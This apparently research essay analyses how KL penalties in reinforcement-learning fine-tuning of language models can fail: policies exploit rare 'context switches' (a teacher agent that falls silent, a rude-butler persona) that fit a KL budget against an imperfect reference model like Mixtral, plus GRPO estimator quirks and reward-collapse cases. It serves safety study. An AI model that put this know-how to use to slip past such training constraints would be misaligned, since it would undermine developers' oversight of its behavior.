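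A single opening token can have lasting effects even without a KL budget. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) examines how the first token of an answer to a math problem, such as "First" or "Okay", influences the length of the reasoning that follows. The first token changed the model's later predictions mainly at a small fraction of positions. These were more common early in the text, but some came much later. The paper's hypothesis is that the first token affects length mainly through these few sensitive positions. The effect lasts, as it does in a context switch, but most later predictions hardly change. Mixtral's predictions for the teacher's turns, by contrast, changed from talk to silence.

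The token-swapping experiments in *Sparse but Critical* worked in both directions. With one of the training methods, inserting fewer than 40 of the trained model's tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy on a set of competition math problems from about 8% to 25%. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses lowered its accuracy to 8%, so a few ordinary tokens could spoil good reasoning.

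Most of the tokens the trained model chose were already plausible under the base model. At the positions where the two models differed most, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. The silent teacher, by contrast, had to start with a token that was unlikely under Mixtral.

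## Whether the human would have charged more than the imitator

After a few blank turns, Mixtral, the reference model, predicted more blank turns, so it is unclear in what sense the teacher's later silence was strange. The KL penalty's only standard of normal behavior is the reference model's predictions, and continued silence matched them.

But the reference model is only a stand-in for the demonstrators. To see whether it is a good one, compare the KL from the reference model with the KL from the demonstrators themselves:

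KL(policy || demonstrator) = KL(policy || reference) + average of ln[ reference's probability / demonstrator's probability ]

The average is over the episodes the policy produces. This last term is the gap between the imitator and the human. It is large when the policy often does things that are much more likely under the reference model than they would be from a person.

Suppose that after several blank turns Mixtral gives another blank turn a probability of 95%, while a real teacher would leave the next turn blank only 5% of the time. Twenty more blank turns would then add about 1 nat to the KL from Mixtral and about 60 nats to the KL from the teacher.

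### What imitation training checks

Imitation training reduces KL(human || model), and Cohen and colleagues point out that a small value of this quantity is typically all one can expect from an imitator. This KL is an average over what people do, whereas the gap above is an average over what the policy does.

Mistakes in rare contexts barely affect the training loss. If people reach some context in one episode out of a million, an error of 100 nats there adds only 0.0001 nats to the loss. A policy that always steers into that context gives it a weight of 1 instead of one in a million. There is also a 37% chance that the context never appears in a million independent training episodes.

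The direction of the KL also matters within a single context. Suppose teachers always speak after several blank turns, but the model gives 95% probability to another blank turn and splits the other 5% among the teachers' replies in the right proportions. Each real reply is then 20 times too unlikely, an error of ln 20, or about 3 nats. In a one-in-a-million context, that adds about 0.000003 nats to the loss. Yet a policy that stays silent there has an infinite KL from the teachers, because teachers never do.

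Low loss somewhat limits inhuman behavior. If people never do a certain thing, and KL(human || model) over whole episodes is ε, then the model's probability of doing it is at most 1 − e^(−ε), or roughly ε when ε is small. An error of 0.01 nats keeps that probability below 1%. But a policy can make a 1% event certain with a KL penalty of 4.6 nats. To ensure that no policy can make the event certain with a penalty of 10 nats, designers would need an error below 0.000045 nats for the whole episode.

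For human text, nobody can check whether the KL penalty would have been larger if measured against the human instead of the imitator. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the KL from the data to the model can't be estimated in general, because the true probabilities of the data are unknown. Developers measure a loss that is the sum of this KL and the unpredictability of the text itself, so they don't know how much of the loss is the model's error.

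Chen and colleagues also prove that the error can grow with response length, even for a family of models with one adjustable number. For every training method that picks a model from the family, there is some source of data on which the error has at least a one-in-four chance of being *H*/(4*n*) nats or more, where *H* is the number of tokens in a response and *n* the number of training examples. With 256 tokens, reducing this bound to 0.000045 nats takes about 1.4 million examples.

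Training more reliably secures *coverage*, meaning that the model doesn't give human responses far too little probability. If KL(human || model) is 1 nat, at most 17% of human responses can be a thousand or more times less likely under the model than under the human distribution. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the KL after training grew in proportion to length while coverage stayed about the same. Coverage explains why a pretrained model is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, since the model already gives good responses some probability, but it doesn't prevent the model from giving probability to bad ones too.

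### Two small divergences and an infinite one

The policy and the demonstrator can both be close to the reference model in KL divergence without the policy being close to the demonstrator. KL divergence differs in this way from ordinary distance, where two towns that are each within a mile of a third must be within two miles of each other.

KL doesn't satisfy this rule, called the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that for any ε above zero, KL(policy || reference) and KL(demonstrator || reference) can both be at most ε while KL(policy || demonstrator) is infinite.

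In the proof, the demonstrator's coin always lands tails, while the reference model's and the policy's coins both land heads with probability ε/2 (or one half, if ε is more than 1). When ε is 0.01, that probability is 0.5%, and the demonstrator's KL from the reference model is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats. The policy's KL from the reference model is zero. But the policy sometimes produces heads, which the demonstrator never does, so the policy's KL from the demonstrator is infinite.

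The policy's KL from the demonstrator is infinite only because the demonstrator's coin never lands heads. If it landed heads one time in a billion, the KL would be only 0.07 nats, because the policy itself rarely produces heads. So the proposition rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the gap is large in practice. For the gap to be large but finite, the policy must often do something that the demonstrator hardly ever does.

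A context switch can make a policy's KL from the reference model much smaller than its KL from a person. Suppose that a person and the model would each produce a certain odd opening with a probability of one in a million. After it, the person would stay silent on one turn in a thousand, while the model assigns silence a probability of 99% on every turn. Because the opening is so rare, this mistake adds less than 0.0005 nats to the training loss over 100 turns. A policy that always uses the opening and then stays silent for 100 turns has a KL of 14.8 nats from the model, which is within a budget of 20 nats, but 705 nats from the person.

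### One conversation in 22,000

Cohen and colleagues guess that the agent's KL from the process that generated the data was above 10 nats, although its KL from Mixtral was at most 10. They reason that an agent within 10 nats of a process can't make an event certain if the event's probability under that process is below e^-10, or about one in 22,026. They don't find it plausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

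This is a judgment about teachers, not a measurement. It's reasonable, and I suspect most readers would share it, but the arithmetic is weaker than it looks.

The 10-nat agent kept the lesson silent with only moderate success. If it did so in half of its lessons, a rate of one in 22,026 in the data implies a KL of at least 4.3 nats, not 10. For that minimum to exceed 10 nats, such silence would have to occur in fewer than one in 1.9 billion conversations. The 20-nat agent stayed silent much more consistently. Showing in the same way that its KL from the data was above 20 nats would still require a rate below about one in 485 million, and rates this low are hard to judge from intuition about teachers.

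The estimate also depends on which conversations one counts. The KL is measured from the opening transcript that the experimenters supplied, so the relevant rate is the one among conversations that begin that way. Besides records of lessons, transcripts on the web can also include worksheets with the teacher's lines left empty for students to fill in, or pages where a scraper kept the speaker labels but lost the words.

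### Right about the data, wrong about teachers

Mixtral could therefore model its data correctly and still be wrong about how real teachers behave. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is broken so that every teacher turn is blank, and real teachers leave one turn in 1,000 blank. After three blank turns, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that the transcript is broken, so a perfect model of this data would predict more silence with near certainty. A policy that stays silent for 20 turns has a KL of 9.2 nats from that model and 138 nats from real teachers.

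*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) states the general rule that before blaming an outcome on model error, one has to know that the training data don't imply it. The rule came out of a debate about empty outputs. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for a translation model's most probable output for each sentence and found that it was empty more than half the time. They considered this a massive failure of the model.

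In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) found the same thing in a larger model. For 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, the most probable reply from the base LLaMA-7B model was an empty one. In two versions fine-tuned on full answers, the figure fell to 16% and 7.7%. This is the closest published evidence on how probable silence is under a base model, though the prompts were single instructions rather than lessons.

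Their explanation holds even for a perfectly trained model, which has to reproduce the probabilities in its data. A scientific paper might have 2^100 equally good abstracts, and a data set might have a tiny share of its abstracts replaced by one of ten bad texts. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the most probable output once the share of bad texts passes about 8 in 10^30. LLaMA's behavior fits this explanation, since its most probable reply was usually empty for open-ended requests, while most of the exceptions were factual questions with one answer.

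The most probable output can still be very improbable. If one abstract in a trillion is bad, a policy that always writes one particular bad text has a KL divergence of about 30 nats from the reference model. Always writing one particular good abstract would take 69 nats, but a policy that copies the reference model writes good abstracts with no divergence. So an empty most-probable reply shows that a trace of silence in the data can go unnoticed in ordinary samples, and a run of blank turns can then make that trace the leading explanation. It doesn't show that the first silence adds little KL divergence.

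Models also make real errors about their data. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured these errors by replacing the human source with a language model whose probabilities they could compute. They trained new models on a million sentences from this source, then compared the new models' probabilities with the source's on 500,000 other sentences. The new models underestimated the probability of sentences from the source, especially rare ones.

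Some of the missing probability had gone to damaged text. LeBrun and colleagues swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens, up to 30 times per sentence, and found that the imitator gave the heavily damaged sentences too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences reduced how much it underestimated the probability of genuine ones, but the improvement leveled off. Noise in the data can't explain these errors, because LeBrun and colleagues compared the imitator's probabilities with those of the source itself.

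The models were GPT-2-sized and the texts were single sentences, so the errors may differ in size for current models. The task was also easier than imitating people, since the source and most of the imitators had the same kind of architecture. Still, a KL-limited policy can exploit this kind of error, where the imitator assigns too much probability to text the source would hardly ever write.

Cohen and colleagues don't report what share of teachers' turns are blank in comparable training text, or how often real teachers stay silent when they take over a lesson that has already gone quiet. Both figures would help to settle where Mixtral's silence came from.

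### When people carry on too

Sometimes the imitator also predicts people correctly. Someone who starts a message in verse usually finishes it in verse, and a teacher who announces a silent exercise stays silent until it is over. Even the silent lesson may partly be such a case, because a real teacher might conclude that the student has left when both sides of a chat have sent nothing for a while. The KL for the next step is then low because the imitator accurately predicts what a person would do.

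Suppose one teacher in 10,000 conducts entire lessons in character as a rude butler. A policy that always copies this teacher has a KL of 9.2 nats from both a perfect imitator and the real population of teachers, so better imitation wouldn't change the penalty. A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to do every time what one person in 22,026 does.

The demonstrators are usually a group, so the policy can also imitate just one of them. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had all written equal shares of the examples, a policy that always wrote like one of them would have had a KL divergence of at most ln 40, or 3.7 nats, from a perfect imitator of the group. The safety case then depends more on the least careful contractor than on the average one.

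There is less evidence on how closely people and models agree once a text becomes repetitive. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, asked people to predict the next word in five texts with repeated passages. GPT-2's predictions were close to theirs the first time a passage appeared, but diverged quickly once remembering earlier text could help. The researchers traced the difference to particular attention heads. Making those heads favor recent words made the model's predictions much more like people's.

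The divergence may arise because the model predicts better than people do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes part of the growing difference between models and people to the models' near-perfect memory of earlier words. But the KL depends on what people would write next, which neither paper measures. Someone who reads six blank turns may well expect a seventh, but would still say something if asked to take the teacher's place.

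### What a KL bound still guarantees

A KL limit does guarantee something about the reference model's own probabilities. Let *p* be the reference model's probability that some event happens during an episode, and let *D* be the policy's total KL. Then

policy's probability of the event ≤ (*D* + ln 2) / ln(1/*p*)

This follows from a result in Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), *Fano's inequality for random variables*. Write *q* for the policy's probability of the event. By the two-action formula, *D* is at least

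*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The terms that involve only *q* add up to *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), which is at least −ln 2, and the term with ln(1 − *p*) is never negative. So *D* ≥ *q* ln(1/*p*) − ln 2, and rearranging gives the bound.

| Reference model's probability of the event | Limit with 10 nats | Limit with 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 77% | none |
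| One in a trillion | 39% | 75% |
| e^(−100), about one in 10^43 | 11% | 21% |
| e^(−1,000) | 1.1% | 2.1% |

With 20 nats, a policy might still produce an event in a fifth of its episodes even though the reference model would practically never produce it. The shortcut doesn't explain this, since the exact two-action formula gives 20.5% instead of 21%. The reference model's probability of the event would have to be about 10^(−899) to hold the policy's rate to 1%.

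A long run of behavior can be that improbable if the reference model keeps assigning each step a low probability. If it always gives a strange reply a probability of 0.001, a run of 1,000 such replies has a probability of 10^(−3,000), and a KL budget of 20 nats allows the run in at most 0.3% of episodes. But under the earlier mixture, which gave a 2% weight to a writer who always says "ok", 1,000 replies of "ok" have a probability of at least 2%, so the bound doesn't limit how often they occur.

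The demonstrators' probability can't replace *p*. If people would do something with probability e^(−100) and the reference model gives it e^(−10), a policy can do it every time with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model. Even the strongest guarantee, that an event with probability zero stays impossible, hardly applies to language models, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.

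### The budget or the reference model

To find the source of a failure, one can ask whether the behavior would still fit within the budget if the KL were measured from the real demonstrators. The examples above come out differently:

| Behavior | KL from the reference model | KL from the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Rude butler, like one teacher in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 9.2 |
| 20 blank turns, learned from broken transcripts | 9.2 | 138 |
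| 100 silent turns after an odd opening that the model misjudges | 14.8 | 705 |

The budget would allow the butler even with a perfect reference model, and only a smaller budget or a more select group of demonstrators would prevent it. The two silences result from errors in the reference model. If the penalty used the teachers' own probabilities, either silence would far exceed a 20-nat budget. More training on the same data might correct the model's probability for the opening, but it would only make its predictions on the broken transcripts more confident.

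A behavior can have a large KL from the demonstrators without being harmful. A proof that no demonstrator could have written is an example, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could also limit superhuman ability. In the silent teacher case, their guess about real lessons suggests that the fault lay in the reference model, Mixtral, and the guess is probably right about teachers. It is unknown whether the fault came from Mixtral's training text or from what Mixtral learned from it.

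## When an optimizer will find a switch and pay for it

A policy can fail to make a context switch even when the switch fits within its KL limit. The switch has to raise the reward by more than it raises the penalty, and training has to sample it in the first place. Rarity matters much more for the second condition. A switch that is ten times less likely under the reference model adds only 2.3 nats more to the KL divergence, but random sampling takes ten times as long to produce it.

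### The return that makes a switch worthwhile

Suppose a policy can either make a switch of reference probability *p* or carry on as usual. Let *G* be the extra return from switching, which is the additional reward over the rest of the episode minus β times any additional KL from the later steps. If the policy switches with probability *q*, the part of the objective that depends on *q* is

*qG* − β × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

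The bracket is the two-action formula again. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with unreliable rewards, works out its derivative, which is the log-odds of the action under the policy minus its log-odds under the reference model. The objective is highest where β times this difference equals *G*:

ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *G*/β

So the reward multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(*G*/β), which is Korbak and colleagues' result applied to a single choice. The policy switches more often than not when the right-hand side is positive, that is, when

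*G* > β × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]

With β at 0.1 and *p* at one in a million, the threshold is 1.38. The optimal policy changes quickly around it:

| Extra return *G* | How often the optimal policy switches |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% |
| 1.0 | 2.2% |
| 1.2 | 14% |
| 1.38 | 50% |
| 1.6 | 90% |
| 2.0 | 99.8% |

The switch can still be harmful when the return is below the threshold. At *G* = 1, the policy switches in one episode out of 46, about 22,000 times as often as the reference model.

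The same rule holds at every step of a longer episode. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result, in which the optimal policy is computed backward from the last step. At each step, the policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(*Q*/β) and rescales, where *Q* includes all the rewards and KL penalties that follow if the policy continues optimally.

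A switch therefore competes with the best the policy can do without switching, not with what the reference model would have earned, so a reward the policy can earn honestly gives some protection. Suppose a switch is worth 1.5 more than the reference model's ordinary behavior. If the policy can't improve on that behavior in any other way, it will switch in about three out of four episodes. If it can also learn to teach better, for a net gain of 1.2, a switch is worth only 0.3 more than good teaching, and the policy will switch in about one episode in 50,000.

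Limiting the reward also helps. If an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *G* can't exceed 1. At β = 0.1, the policy then can't produce a switch more than half the time if the switch's reference probability is below about one in 22,000.

### Why longer episodes favor switches

Suppose switching adds 0.01 reward at every later step and no KL after the trigger. In a 50-step episode, *G* is 0.5, and the optimal policy almost never switches. In a 200-step episode, *G* is 2, and it almost always does. With the same behavior and coefficient, the extra reward outweighs the KL penalty for the trigger once the episode has more than about 138 later steps. Similarly, the silent teacher with the 20-nat budget left more of its turns blank in longer lessons, though it had a fixed budget instead of a coefficient.

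If *g* is the gain per step, the number of steps needed is

β × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *g*

Doubling β doubles this number to 276 steps, and making the switch a million times rarer (one in a trillion) also only doubles it.

A running cost matters more. Each nat of KL at a later step takes β off the gain from that step:

| KL added at each later step | Net gain per step | Steps before the switch pays |
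|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 138 |
| 0.01 nats | 0.009 | 154 |
| 0.05 nats | 0.005 | 276 |
| 0.1 nats | 0 | never |

In the last row, the per-step penalty cancels the per-step gain, so no episode is long enough to offset the penalty on the switch. A weighted KL penalty can therefore rule out a strange behavior that stays slightly unlikely under the reference model.

A switch also stops being worthwhile when too little time remains, which happens at about step 862 of a 1,000-step episode. Training on short episodes would prevent such switches, but an agent can't learn to do a week's work from 50-step episodes.

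### Averaging the penalty

These thresholds assume that the objective adds up the KL from all the tokens. If it averages the KL over the tokens but still counts the total reward, the one-time penalty for a trigger shrinks as the episode grows. For a switch of one in a million at β = 0.1:

| Tokens in the episode | Return needed if the objective sums the KL | Return needed if it averages the KL |
|---|---|---|
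| 100 | 1.38 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 1.38 | 0.00014 |

If the objective averaged the penalty but not the rewards, a switch that gains 0.01 per token would produce a net gain after 12 tokens instead of 138. Averaging both would shrink them by the same factor, so the switch would again need 138 tokens.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models on math and code, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. It divides both the reward term and the KL penalty by the length of the response. Among responses of equal length, this division doesn't change the balance between reward and KL.

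However, GRPO also changes the balance by rescaling rewards. As the formula in *ARMOR* shows, it subtracts the group's average from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses earn the same reward and the eighth earns more, the eighth's score is about 2.6, whether it earned 1 more or 0.001 more. GRPO doesn't rescale the penalty this way, so a coefficient large enough to outweigh a tiny gain in raw reward may fail to outweigh the same gain after rescaling.

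Whether an optimizer finds a trigger also depends on where the code applies the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common choices. One subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the gradient for each token includes the KL at later tokens. The other, which GRPO made popular, adds the penalty directly to the training loss. The gradient of the penalty is then computed with the sampled text held fixed, so it includes only each token's own KL. With this second choice, a trigger gets no credit for making later penalties small, but it still gets credit for the reward that follows, which may be enough for the optimizer to learn it.

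Shah and colleagues show that when the KL is estimated with the plain log-ratio and added to the loss as a penalty, the penalty's gradient is zero on average. A developer could therefore set a large coefficient and get no systematic pull toward the reference model. This setting made training unstable in the paper's experiments.

GRPO uses a different estimate, whose gradient isn't zero but is biased. A little algebra on the GRPO formula shows that, within a given context, this gradient pushes toward a lower KL(reference || policy), whereas the usual penalty is on KL(policy || reference). GRPO's version mainly penalizes a policy for abandoning what the reference model does, and it hardly matters how rare the new behavior is under the reference model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calculates the optimum for this kind of penalty when the policy chooses among several strategies.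 The other strategies together get a share of at most β/*G*, where *G* is the best strategy's lead in reward over the next best. At β = 0.1 and *G* = 1, the policy uses the best strategy at least 90% of the time, even if the reference model would use it one time in a million. With the usual penalty, the policy would use it 2.2% of the time.

Real training only estimates these gradients from samples, and it may stop long before it reaches the optimum. But the same switch can incur very different penalties in two runs with the same β, so we can't tell much from β alone about how well a run is protected.

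### How training comes across a switch

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy has tried. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, it produces an opening of probability *e*^(−10) once in about 22,000 episodes on average. The number of tries grows much faster than the return that would justify the switch:

| Reference probability | Return needed at β = 0.1 | Average tries until it first occurs |
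|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| *e*^(−10) | 1.00 | 22,026 |
| One in a million | 1.38 | 1 million |
| One in a trillion | 2.76 | 1 trillion |

A gain of 0.01 per step over 1,000 steps could easily outweigh the KL penalty for the one-in-a-trillion switch, but no training run would sample that switch by chance.

For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained on about two million episodes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 360,000 responses, with eight responses to each of 7,500 math problems on each of six passes. In that many responses, an opening with probability *e*^(−10) would appear about 16 times, and one with a probability of one in a million would have a 30% chance of appearing at least once.

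The optimizer also has to sample the switch more than once. PPO and GRPO usually clip their updates, so an update stops pushing an action's probability up once it has risen by about 20%. If each occurrence raises the probability by 20%, the average wait for the next is five-sixths as long, and the waits add up to six times the first. A one-in-a-million switch would then need around six million episodes to become likely. A looser clip shortens the wait. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team compared upper limits of 20% and 28% on the same 7-billion-parameter math model. With the looser limit, training more often turned tokens to which the base model gave very low probability into the top choice.

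The penalty also slows the optimizer down. *SAGE* (2026) points out that the usual penalty holds back improbable responses even when they earn a reward, because the optimal policy only multiplies their small reference probability.

But the policy can sometimes learn a switch in steps. Suppose the trigger consists of three tokens with a probability of about 3.6% each, which multiply to roughly *e*^(−10). If only the complete trigger raises the reward, the policy has to produce all three tokens together by chance, which takes about 22,000 tries on average. If each token raises the reward by itself, the policy can learn them one after another, at about 28 tries each, or 84 in total. Silence in the text-chat lesson can be learned this way, since even one blank turn saves tokens and leaves room for another reply.

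Raising the budget gradually, as Cohen and colleagues did, can help in the same way. With only 0.1 nats, a policy can produce an opening of probability *e*^(−10) in about 2% of episodes, about 400 times as often as the reference model. So once training starts to favor the opening, it gets many more examples of what follows, well before the budget allows the policy to use that opening in every episode.

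A policy can also learn a behavior on prompts where it is common and carry it over to prompts where it is rare. Ye and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which all prompts share some of the parameters that determine the answer. An update that favors an answer on one prompt then makes that answer more likely on all the others. So a reply that is nearly impossible after most prompts may still spread to those prompts if a few others make it likely.

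Finally, training doesn't have to find one particular trigger. If a thousand openings lead to the same context, and each has a probability of one in a million, the policy will produce one of them about once in a thousand episodes. If the policy uses all of them in their usual proportions, the penalty is also smaller, at 6.9 nats instead of 13.8.

### What reinforcement learning amplifies in practice

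Five studies show which behaviors training finds and amplifies. All of them concern math problems and none involves a harmful context switch, so they are analogies. They are useful mainly for seeing how much a KL penalty restrains a policy and how unlikely a behavior can be under the starting model and still be found by training.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a context switch, because it examines the format of whole answers. The researchers trained language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. It included several sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format. Two sets gave solutions as code in different styles, and a third used ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

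Within the first pass through the problems, the models began producing nearly all their answers in one format. A model with 150 million parameters started with 62% of its answers in one code style and 28% in the other, but ended up using the second style almost exclusively.

The threshold formula may explain why the penalty didn't prevent this. Zhao and colleagues used coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. At β = 0.01, a format with a reference probability of 28% needs a lead of only 0.0094 in average reward, or about one percentage point of accuracy. At 0.001, a tenth of a point is enough. In another of their models, the higher coefficient preserved some answers in ordinary language, with similar final accuracy, and removing the penalty gave similar results to the lower coefficient.

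A format resembles a context switch in that the first few tokens of a program make more code likely. But 28% is far more than one in a million, so discovery wasn't a problem here. The outcomes also don't always match the formula's predictions. When the researchers doubled the data in the first code style, the model began with a similar mix of formats but settled on that style, and the model's accuracy fell. The other style had been more accurate at the start. A model with a billion parameters settled on ordinary language, which had been its least common format and wasn't its most accurate. An optimizer can therefore fail to settle on a more rewarding option even when it samples that option often.

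*ARMOR* tests a much wider range of KL coefficients. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter math model without a KL penalty until its accuracy on held-out problems peaked, then used it as the reference model and continued training with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in accuracy. With a coefficient of 1, the model stayed stable but stopped improving.

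The researchers attribute the decline to the policy collapsing onto a narrow set of solution patterns that the reference model already used. Such a collapse can add little KL, since always following a pattern found in one in ten of the reference model's solutions adds only 2.3 nats. Measurements after 100 steps support this explanation. A larger coefficient sharply reduced the KL from policy to reference, but the KL in the other direction, which is large when a policy drops things the reference model does, fell much more slowly. The same kind of answer check produced both the training reward and the held-out score, so the decline wasn't a case of cheating. The result does show that a policy can lose most of the reference model's variety under a substantial penalty.

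The collapse that Ye and colleagues describe is closer to cheating. Their reward came from majority voting, where a response scores well if its final answer matches the most common one in its group. Models trained with such rewards often improved at first and then got much worse, until they gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. Ye and colleagues argue that the KL penalty favors this shortcut, because changing the few tokens of the answer adds little KL, while changing the reasoning throughout would add much more.

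Their remedy removes the training signal, including the penalty, from the answer tokens. They argue that a policy could then make its answers agree only by changing its reasoning, and that the resulting KL would grow with the length of the response. The proof assumes that the policy departs from the reference model at a constant fraction of the reasoning tokens. A context switch would violate that assumption. If a few early tokens made reasoning that always ends in the same answer likely under the reference model, the KL wouldn't grow with length. They saw no such switch in their experiments, and training with the remedy remained stable.

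*Sparse but Critical* gives an idea of how unlikely the tokens favored by training usually are under the reference model. It compares the trained and base models at positions where they differ strongly. Even with DAPO, a GRPO variant with no KL penalty and the looser clip, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices at those positions had a base probability below 1%. With the more conservative method, almost none did.

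A few such choices can still matter a lot. On one set of competition problems, replacing about 13 of the base model's tokens per response with the conservatively trained model's choices raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 14%, slightly above the trained model's own score. The DAPO model had improved far more, and matching its accuracy took 230 to 280 replacements per response. Even the first few replacements had a measurable effect when the base model wrote everything after them.

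Improving this way can add a lot of KL. If a policy makes 38 choices certain that each had a 10% chance, it adds 87 nats, while a single one-in-a-million trigger adds 13.8. The trigger fits more easily under a tight KL limit, but training is far more likely to come across the 10% choices.

Whether an optimizer will find a switch and accept its KL penalty depends on the training method, as Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Rebellious Student*. They ran the same model on a problem with and without a correct solution in view. When a response written without the solution was correct, they gave extra weight to the tokens that were less likely with the solution in view. This was meant to reward routes to the answer that the solution wouldn't have suggested.

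On 30 hard problems, they then examined the positions where training had changed the predictions most. Their method made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the top choice more than ten times as often as GRPO did. Raising such a token to a probability of 50% adds at least 2.8 nats of KL divergence at that position. The method also outperformed GRPO on most of the math benchmarks, so these unlikely choices weren't just noise. When they applied the same weighting to incorrect responses as well, training collapsed at around step 40.

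Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of inserting "Wait, let me reconsider." into responses at the point where the model's predictions with and without the solution differed most. On hard problems, this turned wrong answers into right ones about 18% of the time before training, and more than 40% of the time after 100 steps of their method. Under GRPO, the effect of the phrase faded instead. So training can make a model's later behavior either more or less sensitive to a short interruption. They did not test whether a policy would learn by itself to insert a harmful phrase, since they supplied this one and it was helpful.

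### Training without a penalty

Many current training runs have no KL term, especially those that teach reasoning or tool use. At β = 0, the threshold is zero, so any switch that raises the reward at all is worth making, and the only obstacle is the difficulty of finding it.

That difficulty keeps policies fairly close to their starting point. Lambert's RLHF Book slides cite evidence that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those with a small KL from the original model, because it learns from its own samples. The slides also show a run of about a million episodes with no KL penalty (β = 0), and describe it as healthy even though the KL rose and then wandered. Developers now worry more about the policy drifting from the slightly older copy that generates its training text. Clipping and similar methods limit each update but not the total distance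 from the reference model, so many small updates can still add up to a switch.

Where developers do keep the penalty, the coefficient is often small. Under a penalty that sums the KL over tokens, a gain of 1 in reward offsets 1/β nats:

| Coefficient | Where it appears | KL that a gain of 1 offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, according to *ARMOR* | 1,000 nats |
| 0.005 | Ye and colleagues | 200 |
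| 0.04 | the original setting in TRL, a training library | 25 |
| 0.05 | Open Instruct, another library, according to Lambert | 20 |

Several of these runs use GRPO or apply the penalty in the loss, so the last column is only a rough guide. Even so, at 0.001 the penalty would hardly deter any switch that training could find. Larger coefficients have drawbacks too. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), GRPO with β = 0.04 took longer to collapse but reached much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts instead.

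Some developers have found reasons to bring the penalty back. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, trained agents that operate websites and phone apps. At most steps, several actions would be reasonable, but the reward counts only the one in the training data as correct. With a moderate KL penalty, scores on recorded data better predicted whether the agents could complete real tasks. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength to make training reliable, and a coefficient large enough for that may still be too small to prevent a switch in a long episode.

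## Reference models that withhold probability when unsure

To make strange behavior keep adding KL, designers can change how the reference model handles uncertainty. A Bayesian mixture averages its hypotheses' predictions, so one hypothesis that predicts silence can make silence fairly likely even when all the others rule it out. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed a *pessimistic imitator*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference model for a KL penalty.

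### The lowest plausible probability

The pessimistic imitator starts with weighted hypotheses about the demonstrator, as a mixture does. At each step it ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is usually tiny. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. When those hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

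Suppose four hypotheses predict a teacher's next turn:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Explain | Ask a question | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| C | 4.9% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| D | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mixture | | 55% | 39.7% | 5.3% |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.01 | | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.05 | | 50% | 40% | 0% |

With α at 0.01, the imitator drops only D and asks the teacher for help 80% of the time. Raising α to 0.05 makes it drop C too and reduces its requests for help to 10% of the time. A smaller α gives more protection but causes more interruptions.

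A policy that makes silence certain has a KL divergence of 2.9 nats from the mixture. The pessimistic imitator assigns silence zero probability because of hypothesis A alone, so a policy with a finite KL limit has to speak or ask for help.

The same reasoning applies to the optimizing twins in the theorem on unprecedented events. If a twin is still among the kept hypotheses when its event occurs, its only effect is to make a request for help more likely.

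### A budget that covers the real demonstrator

Suppose the true demonstrator is among the kept hypotheses. A minimum can't exceed any of the numbers it is taken over, so the imitator's probability for every action is at most the demonstrator's. Therefore, for every action *a*,

ln[policy(*a*) / imitator(*a*)] ≥ ln[policy(*a*) / demonstrator(*a*)]

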